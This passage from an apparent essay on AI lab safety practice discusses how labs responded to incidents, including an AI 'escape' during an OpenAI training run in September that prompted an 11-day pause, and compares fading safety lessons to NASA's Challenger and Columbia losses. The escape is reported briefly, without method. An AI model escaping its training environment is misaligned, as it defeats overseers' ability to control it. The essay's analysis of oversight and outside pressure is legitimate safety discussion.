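Belief in the danger has mostly led labs to create teams, set thresholds and make promises, which are easy to maintain until they interfere with other work. The Opus 4 safeguards are the main exception. OpenAI stopped training only after incidents, and Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise while competitors were gaining ground and before the summer's break-ins had made caution popular.

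The beliefs still matter, because somebody has to decide what an incident means. A company whose staff had never heard of losing control of AI might have called the September escape a network fault, fixed it in an afternoon and restarted the run. OpenAI paused for 11 days, though no known victim was demanding an explanation. Its staff already had a theory of why such an escape was serious and a framework with a level called "Critical", and some of them had wanted this kind of pause for years. But the escape also came two months after the Hugging Face hack, when politicians, journalists and OpenAI's own employees were watching closely. A similar escape in 2025 might have led to a much smaller response.

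Robinson concluded that the push for safety has to come from outside the companies. The evidence mostly supports him, since the attorneys general created the clearest power to stop a release and Anthropic said it wasn't in a position to pause alone. Outside pressure is also limited, because outsiders learned of the September escape only when OpenAI told them.

Changes that follow an accident can also wear off. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joints, reorganised its safety staff and didn't fly a shuttle for more than two years. In 2003 it lost *Columbia* and another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had broken off during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had come off on so many earlier flights that managers had stopped treating it as a danger.
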